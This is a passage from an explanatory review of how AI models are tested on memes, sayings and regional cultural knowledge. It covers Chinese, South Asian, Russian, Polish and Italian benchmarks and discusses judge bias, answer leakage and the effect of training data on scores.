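| Caption | "Plants:" introduces the plants' reaction | Treating "Plants:" as a title for the picture |
| Template | People use this puppet for awkwardness or guilt | Looking for a monkey in the film's plot |
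| Allusion | Thanos killed half of all life, and the films largely ignored plants | Describing a different scene |
| Situation | Where the meme appeared, for example among film fans | Reading it as a serious post about the environment |

A model could also get all of this right and still fail to explain the joke, if it failed to infer that plants count as life and that the puppet's embarrassment is theirs. That would be weak inference, whereas failing to recognise Thanos would be missing knowledge, the only one of the two problems that looking things up would help with.

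Explaining a meme doesn't always require all these steps. Of the 1,458 Chinese phrase memes in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025), only 525 have a clear origin. For the others, a reader mainly needs to know how people use the phrase.

### Which parts models miss

For MemeBench, Wang and colleagues collected 1,253 Chinese and English memes between June and December 2025, about half of them about anime, comics and games. An annotator explained each meme, and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the explanation into a checklist with an average of 12 points. The points are divided into four parts: the picture and caption, the people or things they refer to, the background a reader needs, and how the joke works. A model passes a part only if two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, both find all of that part's points in its answer. It fully succeeds on a meme if it passes all four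 parts.

The table gives the results for five of the 26 models, and for two people who explained 150 of the memes:

| | Picture and caption | References | Background | Joke | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 97.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% | 38.3% |
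| Kimi K2.5 | 71.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% |

Full success is a very strict standard. If a model covered each point with the same probability *q*, independently of the others, it would cover an average checklist completely with probability *q*^12.2. A success rate of 60.3% would require a *q* of 0.96. In practice, a model that doesn't recognise a character will miss several points at once, so the true share of points covered is probably lower. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not necessarily misunderstand the other 40% of the memes. The human baseline is high because both people spoke Chinese and English and knew online meme culture well.

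Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on a test for which it had helped write the checklists and judge the answers. GPT-5.1 also ranked it first when judging alone, so Gemini's own judging doesn't explain the ranking, though the checklists might still suit its way of explaining things. The choice of judge has more effect on the main finding, that models describe pictures better than they supply background. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gap is 23 points when it judges its own answers but 10 when GPT-5.1 judges them alone. All 26 models have such a gap under either judge, so the finding seems sound, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

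When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the picture, the references and the background right, it also explained the joke 98% of the time. But choosing the right background already takes some inference, so this figure doesn't show that the model rarely fails through weak inference. Another meme shows Zhuge Liang, a strategist in a classic Chinese novel, holding an Oscar after the funeral of his rival Zhou Yu. The joke is that his famous weeping at the funeral was an act. One model saw an ancient official with an Oscar and interpreted the scene as political scheming. Even a model that recognised Zhuge Liang would have to pick this episode from the many stories about him.

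Wang and colleagues also let models search the web. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 40.9% to 44.1% with an ordinary search, and to 47.8% when the system first looked up likely characters in a database. So missing knowledge caused some of the failures. But more than half of the explanations still failed, and models tended to describe the picture slightly less well after searching, perhaps because the retrieved text distracted them. Telling Sol to reason aloud made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because the standard instructions already asked for a step-by-step analysis.

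Claude Opus 5 fully explained 71% of the memes about public life, but only 23% of those about anime, comics and games. Most of this difference probably comes from knowledge, because it is hard to see why inference would be so much weaker on one subject than another.

### With and without a note on the context

In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tried to give models the missing cultural knowledge directly. They collected 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English. For each meme, annotators wrote three explanations and a short note on the cultural context. Thirteen models then explained every meme in one sentence, once from the image alone and once with the note added.

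Giving a model the same meme and instructions with and without a background note can help separate missing knowledge from weak inference. A model that fails on the image alone but succeeds with the note presumably lacked a fact. If it fails both times, it either couldn't use the fact or had another problem, such as a pun it couldn't read. The comparison only works if the note gives the background without explaining the joke.

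With the note, the models' average similarity to the human explanations rose from 44.6 to 56.4 out of 100. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated nine of the models, and their average rating rose from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5. Human raters, who saw 100 memes per language, gave the same nine models an average of 2.75 without the note and 3.54 with it.

The notes often contain part of the answer. One meme is about the cricketers Mushfiqur Rahim and Nurul Hasan Shohan. The note names both players and mentions that they make similar mistakes. One reference explanation repeats this and adds only that the mistake is breaking the stumps before completing the catch. A model could therefore raise its similarity score just by copying the note.

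Another meme shows a sleeve that bunches up when someone pulls a second jumper over the first. A model given only the image explained it as a joke about sweat, but it explained the joke correctly when it was also given the note. The joke doesn't depend on a South Asian custom, so the note probably described the situation itself. Dipto and colleagues count only 34% of the memes as requiring prior cultural knowledge.

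The scores also suggest that models copied from the note. With the note, the small InternVL3.5-2B averaged 63.6 on similarity, well above Gemini 2.5 Flash at 56.6, but the judge gave it only 2.61, compared with 4.23 for Gemini. Dipto and colleagues could have estimated the effect of copying by scoring the notes themselves as answers, but they report no such baseline. Without it, the rise in similarity is very weak evidence that the models lacked knowledge. The judge's ratings are better evidence, since the judge rated InternVL's answers low despite their high similarity, but a note that explains part of the joke will raise those ratings too.

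The team also classified the errors that two models made without the note, and checked which ones the note corrected. Gemini 2.5 Pro's commonest error on English and Hindi memes was to get a person or reference wrong, whereas Gemma 3 12B mostly lacked broader cultural knowledge. Combining the published percentages gives the share of all errors that the note corrected:

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi |
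|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 44% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16% | 22% | 19% |

Most errors remained, even though the notes sometimes revealed part of the joke. Depending on the language, the notes corrected only 9% to 22% of the errors that the annotators attributed to gaps in Gemma's cultural knowledge. A model of Gemma's size may well have trouble using the facts it gets, but a note of two or three sentences may also leave out the fact that matters. Wordplay and mixed languages were especially difficult, and the notes corrected none of Gemini's errors of this kind on Hindi memes.

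### Memes in their original posts

Neither of these benchmarks includes the post in which a meme appeared. *MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,565 memes from five Reddit forums with the text of the post and, where there was one, the top comment. One example is a joke about knowing the difference between a stack and a heap. Programmers will think of two areas of a computer's memory, while most other people will think of tidy and untidy piles.

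In the simplest task, a model decides whether the text explains the meme or the meme illustrates the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 83.2% of the time, or about 66% after correcting for guessing between two options. It was right on 72% of posts from the programmers' forum and about 86% of posts from the two general forums.

The models also had to write down what the poster wanted to achieve. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues take the drop from 83.2 to 44.9 as a sign that models recognise superficial relationships but struggle with the overall meaning. However, the two scores measure different things, and ROUGE-L has the same weakness as the automatic scores for proverb explanations, so the drop is poor evidence of how well the models understood the posters' aims.

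In the error analysis, 41.7% of the simpler models' errors came from interpreting the meme without regard to the post, compared with 22.5% for models with extended reasoning. The most common error among the models with extended reasoning, at 32.9%, was to start with a correct interpretation and depart from it later in the answer.

### Old memes and new ones

Older memes often have a page on Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, and a model trained on that page can reproduce its explanation. If a meme appeared after the model's training data ends, the model must instead infer the meaning from the picture, the caption and any training data about what the meme alludes to.

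An evaluator could use this difference by comparing a model's explanations of memes from before and after its cut-off, the date when its training data ends. The newer memes might simply be harder, so the test would also need a second model with a later cut-off. Suppose that model *A* has the earlier cut-off and model *B* the later one, that the old memes predate both, and that the new memes arose between the two. The advantage of having read about a meme is then roughly

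(*A*_old − *A*_new) − (*B*_old − *B*_new)

where each term is a model's score on one group of memes. If *A* falls from 80% to 50% and *B* from 85% to 75%, the advantage is 30 − 10, or 20 percentage points.

No published experiment seems to have made this comparison for meme explanations. The closest is *AVMeme Exam* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with multiple-choice questions about 1,032 well-known audio and video clips. Models were most accurate on clips from 1980 to 2000 and did worse on those from before 1980 or after 2020. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people have circulated the clips from the middle period more consistently online. That is plausible, but the periods may also differ in their mix of speech, songs and wordless music, and models do worse on wordless music. The dates are also misleading because they refer to the original work. "Never Gonna Give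 You Up" counts as a meme from 1987, although it became one about 20 years later.

A model may also have been trained on text about a meme but be unable to recognise the meme itself. When Jiang and colleagues added the meme's name to the question, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy with sound alone rose from 55.4% to 67.1%. Some names give away the answer, but the name probably also helped the model use information it had learned but couldn't connect to the clip. Lower scores on newer memes could therefore partly reflect a failure to recognise pictures or sounds.

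*MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 100 memes, some classic and others about recent events such as the 2024 US election. A system that added web searches and a database of known memes raised the average human rating from 4.13 to 4.84 out of 5. The averages combine old and new memes, so they don't show whether searching helped mainly with the new ones, which would suggest that GPT-4o already knew the old ones.

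Other collections would also allow a comparison by date. The posts in MemeReaCon run from January 2022 to May 2025, and RuBIN records a year for many of its phrases. For picture memes, evaluators would have to date the template as well as the post, because many new posts reuse old pictures.

*Dancing with Deer* (2025) gives people and GPT-4o the meaning of a recent expression, such as "got rizz", before asking them questions about it. The results therefore depend less on whether they have seen the expression before.

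Meme tests can become less reliable as they age. The memes in MemeBench date from 2025 or earlier, so a model trained in late 2026 may have read explanations of them. The accepted answers can also go out of date. Those in AVMeme Exam reflect how people understood the clips at the end of 2025. If people start using a clip differently, a model that has learned the new use could have a correct answer marked wrong.

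## Do scores follow the amount of text read in a language?

A model can reproduce a saying only if the saying was in its training text, so a model trained on more Russian text should score higher on Russian sayings. This is hard to check because developers often keep their training data secret and any two models differ in many other ways. The most useful evidence comes from Poland, where developers trained existing models further on Polish text and measured how their scores changed.

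### Eight small models on RuBIN

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* compares Gamayun with seven other models of one to two billion parameters on RuBIN's 5,000 questions about Russian phrases. Three are general multilingual models, and the other four are Russian developers' adaptations of such models. The last column gives the scores corrected for guessing.

| Model | Origin | RuBIN score | Corrected |
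|---|---|---|---|
| Gamayun | Trained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens | 35.2% | 13.6% |
| QVikhr | Adaptation of Qwen3 | 33.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens | 32.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion tokens | 32.0% | 9.3% |
| ruadapt | Adaptation of Qwen2.5 | 31.0% | 8.0% |
| meno-tiny | Adaptation of a Qwen model | 29.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9 trillion tokens | 25.0% | 0% |
| VikhrLlama | Adaptation of Llama 3.2 | 25.0% | 0% |

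The total amount of training text doesn't determine the score. Qwen3 trained on about 14 times as many tokens as Gamayun and scored 3.2 points lower. It also did no better than Qwen2.5, which trained on half as many tokens. On MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, however, Qwen3 was almost 14 points ahead of Gamayun.

All eight models have learned very little of this material. Gamayun's corrected score suggests that it had learned about one phrase in seven, whereas on 84% of the same questions, at least half of native speakers' answers were correct.

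With 5,000 questions, the standard error of Gamayun's score is √(0.352 × 0.648/5000), or 0.7 percentage points. Qwen3's is about the same, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Gamayun's 3.2-point lead over Qwen3 is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its 2.2-point lead over QVikhr is less certain, especially since the other models' scores seem to be rounded to whole numbers.

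### Other explanations for Gamayun's lead

The same team built the model and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Practice with multiple-choice questions could also have helped. Small models often fail to pick the right letter even when they can produce the right answer. SmolLM2, another small model, rose above chance on MMLU in this format only after 6 trillion tokens of training. Podolskiy and colleagues therefore had Gemma 3 12B write about 380,000 multiple-choice questions in English and included them in Gamayun's fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. An early version of Gamayun scored 29.0% on MMLU, and the final one scored 46.4%. Most of that gain came before fine-tuning, when the team added instructions with answers to the pretraining data.

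However, the Qwen models had no trouble with the multiple-choice format. Qwen2.5 scored about 60% on MMLU both before and after fine-tuning, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain why it scored lower than Gamayun on RuBIN. Even Llama 3.2 scored 45.6% on MMLU, almost the same as Gamayun, but got 25% on the Russian phrases. The team could settle the matter by comparing the probabilities each model gives to the four full answers, which doesn't require the model to name a letter.

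RuBIN's distractors may be a bigger problem, because Qwen2.5-14B wrote them. A model may assign unusually high probability to text written by a closely related model, and five of the seven models compared with Gamayun are Qwen models or adaptations of them. If this made them choose the distractors more often than Gamayun did, it could explain some or all of Gamayun's lead. This is only a guess, but the team could check it by repeating the test with distractors written by a model from another family. It would not explain Llama's score, since Llama is not related to Qwen.

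### Share of Russian or amount of Russian?

Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the result to a higher proportion of Russian web text in Gamayun's pretraining data. They did not test this explanation, and they do not give the proportion for Qwen3.

A model can read more text in a language even if that language makes up a smaller proportion of its training text. If 20% of Gamayun's training text was Russian, that would be 0.52 trillion tokens. Qwen3 would have read the same amount if only 1.4% of its text was Russian. Qwen3 may well have read more Russian than Gamayun and still learned fewer Russian phrases.

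This could happen because a small model has limited room for knowledge, and text in other languages takes up some of it. In one of the team's experiments, two models with 750 million parameters trained on the same amount of English Wikipedia, but one also trained on three other languages and was worse at predicting English text. Only the training data differed, so this is better evidence than the comparison with Qwen3, although the experiment measured text prediction in general and not knowledge of sayings.

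Forgetting is another possible reason. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, a 2024 study of how models associate foods and clothes with cultures, cites earlier evidence that models periodically forget facts during pretraining. To remember a fact, a model has to meet it again before it has forgotten it. If a proverb makes up a fraction *f* of Russian text and Russian makes up a share *s* of a training run of length *T*, then

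number of encounters = *s* × *f* × *T*

average gap between encounters = 1/(*s* × *f*)

A proverb that occurs once in 2.4 million words of Russian would appear about once every 12 million words of training text if 20% of that text were Russian, and about once every 170 million words if 1.4% were. Training 14 times as long with the lower share would give the model about as many encounters with the proverb, but they would still be about 170 million words apart. Nobody has shown that this spacing explains Gamayun's score, but it is a reason to report both the share and the amount of Russian text.

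The quality of the text matters too. When Podolskiy and colleagues trained small English–Russian models, adding Russian text steadily improved the models' predictions of Russian. In similar English–Chinese models, adding Chinese text beyond a certain point made hardly any difference. The team partly blames the source, a large web collection in which they found many advertisements, nearly empty pages and leftover page code, especially in languages other than English.

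### A benchmark for Polish

The Polish benchmark PLCC gives clearer evidence, because it covers many more models and some of them differ mainly in how much Polish text they were trained on. It has 600 hand-written questions, 100 in each of six categories. Sayings and proverbs are in the vocabulary category, along with slang, dialect words and archaisms. Popular culture is part of two others, "culture and tradition" and "art and entertainment", which also include subjects such as cooking and sculpture. Sayings and popular culture therefore probably make up well under half of the test.

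PLCC scores answers with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. A program first reduces every word in the answer to its dictionary form, because Polish words change their endings. In the Polish version of "to buy a cat in a bag", for example, the word for "cat" appears as *kota*, which the program turns into *kot*. The program then checks whether the answer contains the required words, avoids forbidden ones or gives items in the right order, depending on the question. The model gets a point only if its answer meets every condition.

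These rules give the same result every time and are cheap to apply. Dadas and colleagues report that testing GPT-4o cost less than a dollar. But a long answer has more chances to include the required words. A model that offers three possible endings for a proverb could get the point for one of them, unless the question writer forbade the others.

About half of the questions are open-ended, and many of the rest require more than choosing one option, so guessing should earn much less than 25%. The test has no human baseline, so we can't tell how an average Pole would do.

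The table compares Mistral 7B with Bielik 2.3, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. Bielik's developers built it by enlarging a version of Mistral 7B and continuing its pretraining on Polish text. Dadas and colleagues tested both models in late 2024.

| Category | Mistral 7B | Bielik 2.3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and tradition | 9% | 61% | 52 |
| History | 30% | 76% | 46 |
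| Vocabulary | 16% | 61% | 45 |
| Geography | 27% | 68% | 41 |
| Art and entertainment | 22% | 58% | 36 |
| Grammar | 27% | 49% | 22 |
| Whole test | 21.8% | 62.2% | 40.3 |

Bielik gained most on culture and tradition (52) and least on grammar (22). With 100 questions per category, small differences between gains mean little, but this one is too large to be due to chance alone. A page about Polish customs contains the facts that the test requires, but a model may learn to write correct Polish from ordinary text without learning to answer questions about grammatical rules.

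Some of the gain could come from Bielik's larger size or its fine-tuning on Polish instructions, though size is probably a minor factor. An earlier Bielik with 7 billion parameters, as many as Mistral, scored 46.7%. Bielik 2.3 did about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 37 times as many parameters and scored 60%.

Later results also suggest that more text helps, though each increase helps less. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training corpus has five times as many tokens as its predecessor's. Just over half of the documents are Polish, a fifth are English, and the rest are in 30 other European languages. The new model scored 71.8% on PLCC in January 2026, compared with 65.5% for Bielik 2.6. Its developers also changed the fine-tuning, so we don't know how much of the six-point gain came from the extra text.

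The same paper ranks Bielik first among open models. Bielik answered just one more question correctly, out of 600, than Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about 90 times as many parameters. The two are practically level, which is impressive for a model that runs on a consumer graphics card.

### The strongest general models

A model doesn't have to specialise in Polish to do well on PLCC. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 95.8% in Ociepa and colleagues' comparison, 24 points above Bielik. By May 2026, Codesota's benchmark results page, *The register of Polish-language evaluation* (2026), listed 165 models, the best of which scored 97. Codesota's *Polish Cultural Competency* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a perfect score in geography. PLCC is therefore close to saturation for the best models, although it still separates the smaller ones.

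We don't know how much Polish text Gemini has read. It may have read more than Bielik, or its size may allow it to retain more of what it read. Other companies' scores have not always risen with newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.7% in late 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.0% in the January 2026 table. GPT-4o scored 81.3% and GPT-5.1 77.8%. The drop for Claude is far too large to be sampling error. Perhaps developers shifted training towards code and mathematics, or perhaps the newer models phrased their answers in ways that the rules didn't accept. Reading the failed answers would show which explanation is right.

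### Adding Polish text to the same model

Comparisons between finished models leave too many possible explanations for the scores. The Polish government-funded PLLuM project made a more controlled comparison, reported in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025). The project started from four existing models and made two versions of each. It fine-tuned one version directly on about 77,600 instructions with answers, mostly in Polish. For the other, it continued pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, largely Polish, before applying the same fine-tuning. The table gives the PLCC scores for both versions and for the original developers' own fine-tuned versions.

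| Starting model | Developer's own version | Polish instructions only | Polish pretraining, then instructions | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 24.7% | 58.0% | 33.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 23.0% | 22.3% | 56.3% | 34.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.3% | 32.2% | 67.2% | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8% | 38.7% | 65.2% | 26.5 |

Polish pretraining raised every score by at least 26 points, while training on Polish instructions alone brought almost no improvement. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that instruction training without enough Polish pretraining can even make a model worse. Only the nine-point drop for Llama 3.1 70B is good evidence of that, since the other three changes are small enough to be chance.

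This is the best evidence that training on more text in a language raises scores, because the models in each pair had the same starting point and instructions. A stricter test would train a third version on 150 billion extra tokens of English, to rule out a benefit from further training of any kind, but English text seems very unlikely to add 30 points on Polish customs and vocabulary. Several people worked on both PLLuM and PLCC, but the team reports that it developed the instructions independently of the benchmark, and Bielik, which has separate developers, showed a similar gain.

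The experiment compares no added Polish with a lot of it, so it can't tell us how much is enough. Other PLLuM models give a hint. Some have a licence that forbids commercial use, and these score higher on PLCC than the commercial versions of the same size:

| Model | Commercial use allowed | Non-commercial |
|---|---|---|
| PLLuM 12B chat | 47.0% | 59.5% |
| PLLuM 8x7B chat | 54.2% | 68.2% |

Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, distinguish works that the law lets them use for scientific research from works that they can use in an open model. The non-commercial versions could therefore probably train on more text, including more books and newspapers. If so, copyright law lowered the commercial versions' scores on this test by 12 to 14 points. But the two sets of text would also differ in kind, and copyrighted books may be better sources on Polish culture.

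Scores for the PLLuM models may also not be comparable between papers. Pęzik and colleagues report 60.7% for the chat version of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Ociepa and colleagues list a model of the same name at 38.5%. The two groups may have tested different releases.

The Polish results cast doubt on the Gamayun team's conclusion that small models need multilingual pretraining from scratch to do well on cultural questions. Developers can evidently add a great deal of cultural knowledge to an existing model by continuing its pretraining on enough text. The Russian adaptations in the RuBIN comparison may have gained so little because they relied mainly on fine-tuning. However, the successful Polish models have at least 7 billion parameters. Two smaller Bielik models scored only 27.5% with 1.5 billion parameters and about 41% with 4.5 billion, so a model of Gamayun's size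 may have little room for this knowledge.

### Counting individual facts and names

The amount of Polish or Russian text is only a rough guide to how often a particular saying appears in a model's training data. Some studies count individual items instead. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occurred in the training text with whether a model could recall them at several stages of pretraining. In every language, the model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if it occurred more often. This relationship appeared early in training and became stronger later.

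*From Facts to Folklore* (2025) sorted Bengali terms into five groups by popularity and also found that all six models tended to do better on the more popular ones. Giving the models context helped even with popular terms. In an earlier study of English questions, context had made answers about the most popular subjects less accurate, presumably because the models already knew them well. The contrast suggests that models know even famous Bengali names and dishes less well than famous English ones.

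The relationship is looser for whole cultures. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) counted the foods and clothes that a model had memorised for each of 110 cultures, and the training documents that mentioned each culture. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, so the number of documents accounts for about 45% of the variation in rank for food and 29% for clothing. The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the cultures but at least one item of clothing for only 45. People presumably write much more about other countries' dishes than about their clothes, and a count of all documents about a country would not show this difference.

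The link between these counts and scores is a correlation, and frequent items may be easier for reasons other than their frequency. A famous proverb is likely to be short and to appear in many kinds of text, with explanations and translations, while an obscure one may appear only in lists.

High counts can also be misleading. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models prefer Arab or Western names, foods and places when filling a gap in a sentence about Arab life. In Arabic, the models preferred unsuitable Western words most strongly when the Arab alternative was very frequent in the training text. Many common Arabic names are also ordinary words, so a high count may come mostly from sentences that don't use the word as a name. Film lines that are also everyday remarks have the same problem.

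Even an accurate count of the text measures only what a model has had the chance to learn. *SDUs DAISY* (2026), a test of Danish culture with questions from Wikipedia, argues in its own defence that the models had almost certainly trained on the Danish Wikipedia, so the test measures whether they can retrieve what they read there. A wrong answer does not mean the fact was missing from the training text.

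The missing experiment for sayings would directly vary how often they appear in the training text. Developers could train several copies of a small model on the same Russian text, but change how often each of a few hundred proverbs appears, say 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Each proverb would appear at a different frequency in each copy, so every frequency would be tested on the same mix of easy and hard proverbs. Developers could also vary the kind of text, so that a proverb appears only in conversation for some copies and only in a dictionary that explains it for others. The results would show how many repetitions a model needs to finish a proverb, and whether it needs something besides repetition to explain one.

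## Does a correct answer require knowing what the saying means?

In September 2025, Mensa and colleagues presented ProverbIT, which was intended to test whether models understand what proverbs mean or only remember their wording. Its main task uses 100 Italian proverbs and leaves the real ending of each out of the answer choices, so the correct choice is always "None of the other answers".

The other four options are invented endings that follow a pattern. The table shows this pattern for the researchers' English example and for the Italian equivalent of "out of sight, out of mind", which begins "Far from the eyes...".

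| Ending | "Actions speak..." | "Far from the eyes..." (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Real (not offered) | louder than words | far from the heart |
| Similar sound | prouder than swords | far from the nuns |
| Literal synonym | at higher volume compared to speech | distant from the myocardium |
| Opposite | quieter than words | near the heart |
| Trivial | when they do | one sees little |

### Three versions of the same question

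The instructions ask for the exact proverb. They also say that the options contain no typing errors, because models had tended to assume the user had made a mistake. Mensa and colleagues asked every question three times and counted the majority answer.

They also ran two easier versions, one in which the model writes the ending itself and one that adds the real ending to the options. The table gives results for eight of the 13 models. Its last two columns, calculated from the published counts, cover all 300 answers to the version whose options omit the real ending.

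| Model | Writes the ending | Real ending offered | Real ending missing | Chose synonym | Chose opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91% | 98% | 86% | 11% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89% | 100% | 74% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 96% | 99% | 73% | 26% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without | 93% | 94% | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92% | 93% | 40% | 30% | 17% |
| Grok 3 | 94% | 95% | 26% | 54% | 12% |
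| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 85% | 12% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 75% | 6% | 50% | 20% |

Most models could finish nearly all the proverbs and recognised the real ending when they saw it. When the real ending was missing, the five models that reason at length before answering lost 12 to 29 points, and the other eight lost 28 to 73. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with extended reasoning than without it, so differences between the models don't fully explain the advantage of reasoning.

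Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options, so something must have biased them towards the invented endings or against "none". Llama also had trouble with multiple choice in general. It wrote 88% of the endings correctly but picked the real one only 75% of the time when it was among the options.

### A paraphrase is not a misunderstanding

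Mensa and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memorised patterns rather than a deeper understanding of the proverbs. The scores alone don't support this, because answering correctly requires no understanding. Someone who spoke no Italian but had memorised all 100 proverbs letter by letter could compare the options with the remembered text, find no match and score 100%. Understanding every proverb wouldn't guarantee a good score either, since someone who remembered the wording only loosely might pick the synonym every time and score zero.

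Most of the strong models' errors were of this second kind. Of o3's 300 answers, 39 were wrong, and 34 of those were synonyms. If we accept the synonym as well as "none", o3 and DeepSeek R1 each get 98% right, and Grok 3 gets 81%. Guessing would then score 40%, so Llama's 55% is still poor.

The synonyms are bad answers, because no Italian says "distant from the myocardium" and the instructions ask for the exact proverb. But a model can choose one because it handles wording carelessly or gives too little weight to the word "exactly", even if it knows what the proverb means.

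The opposite endings are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. The Italian proverb "Who sleeps doesn't catch fish" becomes "Who sleeps catches fish", which loses one small word and reverses the lesson. A model that used the meaning should reject this ending, but one that matched wording might well accept it. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the opposite in 17% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, compared with 1% for o3 and DeepSeek R1. Some models that answered quickly therefore seem to have relied on wording, but there is little sign of this in the best reasoning models of mid-2025.

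### What the models wrote before answering

DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 provide full reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes before it answers. Mensa and colleagues analysed 300 traces from each model, counting how often they mentioned each option and the saying's real ending. For both models, the real ending still appeared in traces that led to a wrong answer. They infer that the models can recall the ending but do not detect that it is missing from the options.

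One of the two traces printed in the paper suggests something else. The proverb is "All that glitters is not gold", which in Italian ends in *quel che luccica* ("that which glitters"). DeepSeek R1 recalled this ending, noted that none of the options matched it exactly, and correctly explained that things which look precious may have no value. It then argued that *quel che lucida* was close enough, although this is the sound-alike option and more naturally means "that which polishes". The model had the proverb's wording and meaning right, but it chose an approximate answer when the instructions asked for an exact one.

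In the other trace, Qwen 3 misremembered the proverb about being far from the eyes as ending "near the heart", found those words among the options and chose them. Mensa and colleagues present this as a case where reasoning in English led to a wrong answer, but the model's mistake was in recalling the proverb, and its choice would have been right if the proverb did end that way. Qwen 3 completed only 74% of the proverbs in the version without options, so faulty recall probably explains more of its errors than it does for the other reasoning models.

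Some wrong answers were slips at the last step. In 14 of Qwen 3's 113 wrong answers, the model gave a different option from the one its reasoning trace had ended on, and the trace's option was correct all 14 times. DeepSeek R1 made five such slips in 87 wrong answers.

The options also came in a fixed order, with the sound-alike ending first and "none" last. Gemma 3, the weakest model, chose the first option in 34% of its answers, but we can't tell whether the option's sound or its position led to those choices. Mensa and colleagues suggest shuffling the options in future work.

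A model that always chose "none" would get a perfect score without knowing a single proverb, but it would score zero on the version that includes the real ending. All five reasoning models scored at least 94% on that version, so a general tendency to choose "none" can't explain their results. Reports of ProverbIT results should include scores on both versions.

### Removing the right answer in other subjects

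Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) had already tried making "none" the right answer. In *None of the Others*, they replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" in thousands of exam questions. Some of the questions came from the public test MMLU, and others came from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been online. They reasoned that a model can find a familiar answer by association, but has to understand the subject to reject all the others.

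Accuracy fell by 57% on average on the English MMLU and by 50% on the English version of the private exams. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% loss. On MMLU, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

The last figure, 9%, is hard to explain by memory. A model with no memorised answer and no other relevant knowledge would guess correctly about 25% of the time with four options. A model that scores 9% must be avoiding "none of the others". Models have likely learned to do this because, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest, that option is common in exams but rarely correct. Part of the drop would then come from this habit.

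The private exam results also count against the simplest explanation, that models mainly remembered the test questions with their answers. If they had, the loss should have been much smaller on questions they had never seen, but it was only slightly smaller. Models may still rely on remembered facts, as people do when they reject wrong answers to a factual question. Remembering that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, helps to rule out Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The method therefore separates recognising the right answer from rejecting the alternatives, but both can depend on memory.

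*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used a more balanced design. Every question included a "none" option, which said that no other option was correct. It was the right answer in only a quarter of the four-option questions, and the options were in random order. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none" 58% of the time when it was right and at most 6% of the time when it was wrong. Like most of the reasoning models, it chose "none" too rarely.

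But when Raman and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, reasoning models chose "none" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Their traces suggest that they often treated the task as a trick question. A model given four absurd endings to a proverb might do the same, which would raise its ProverbIT score for a reason unrelated to Italian. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes removing the correct answers from only some questions and reporting two error rates, one for choosing an answer when none is right and one for declining when one is.

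No one seems to have published ProverbIT scores for the models of late 2026, but newer models still have trouble with math questions when the correct answer is missing from the options. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 problems with ten options each and removed the right one. They told models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that a wrong choice would lose a point. For each model, the table covers only the problems it had solved every time in their original form.

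| Model | Picked a wrong option after the right one had gone |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.8% |
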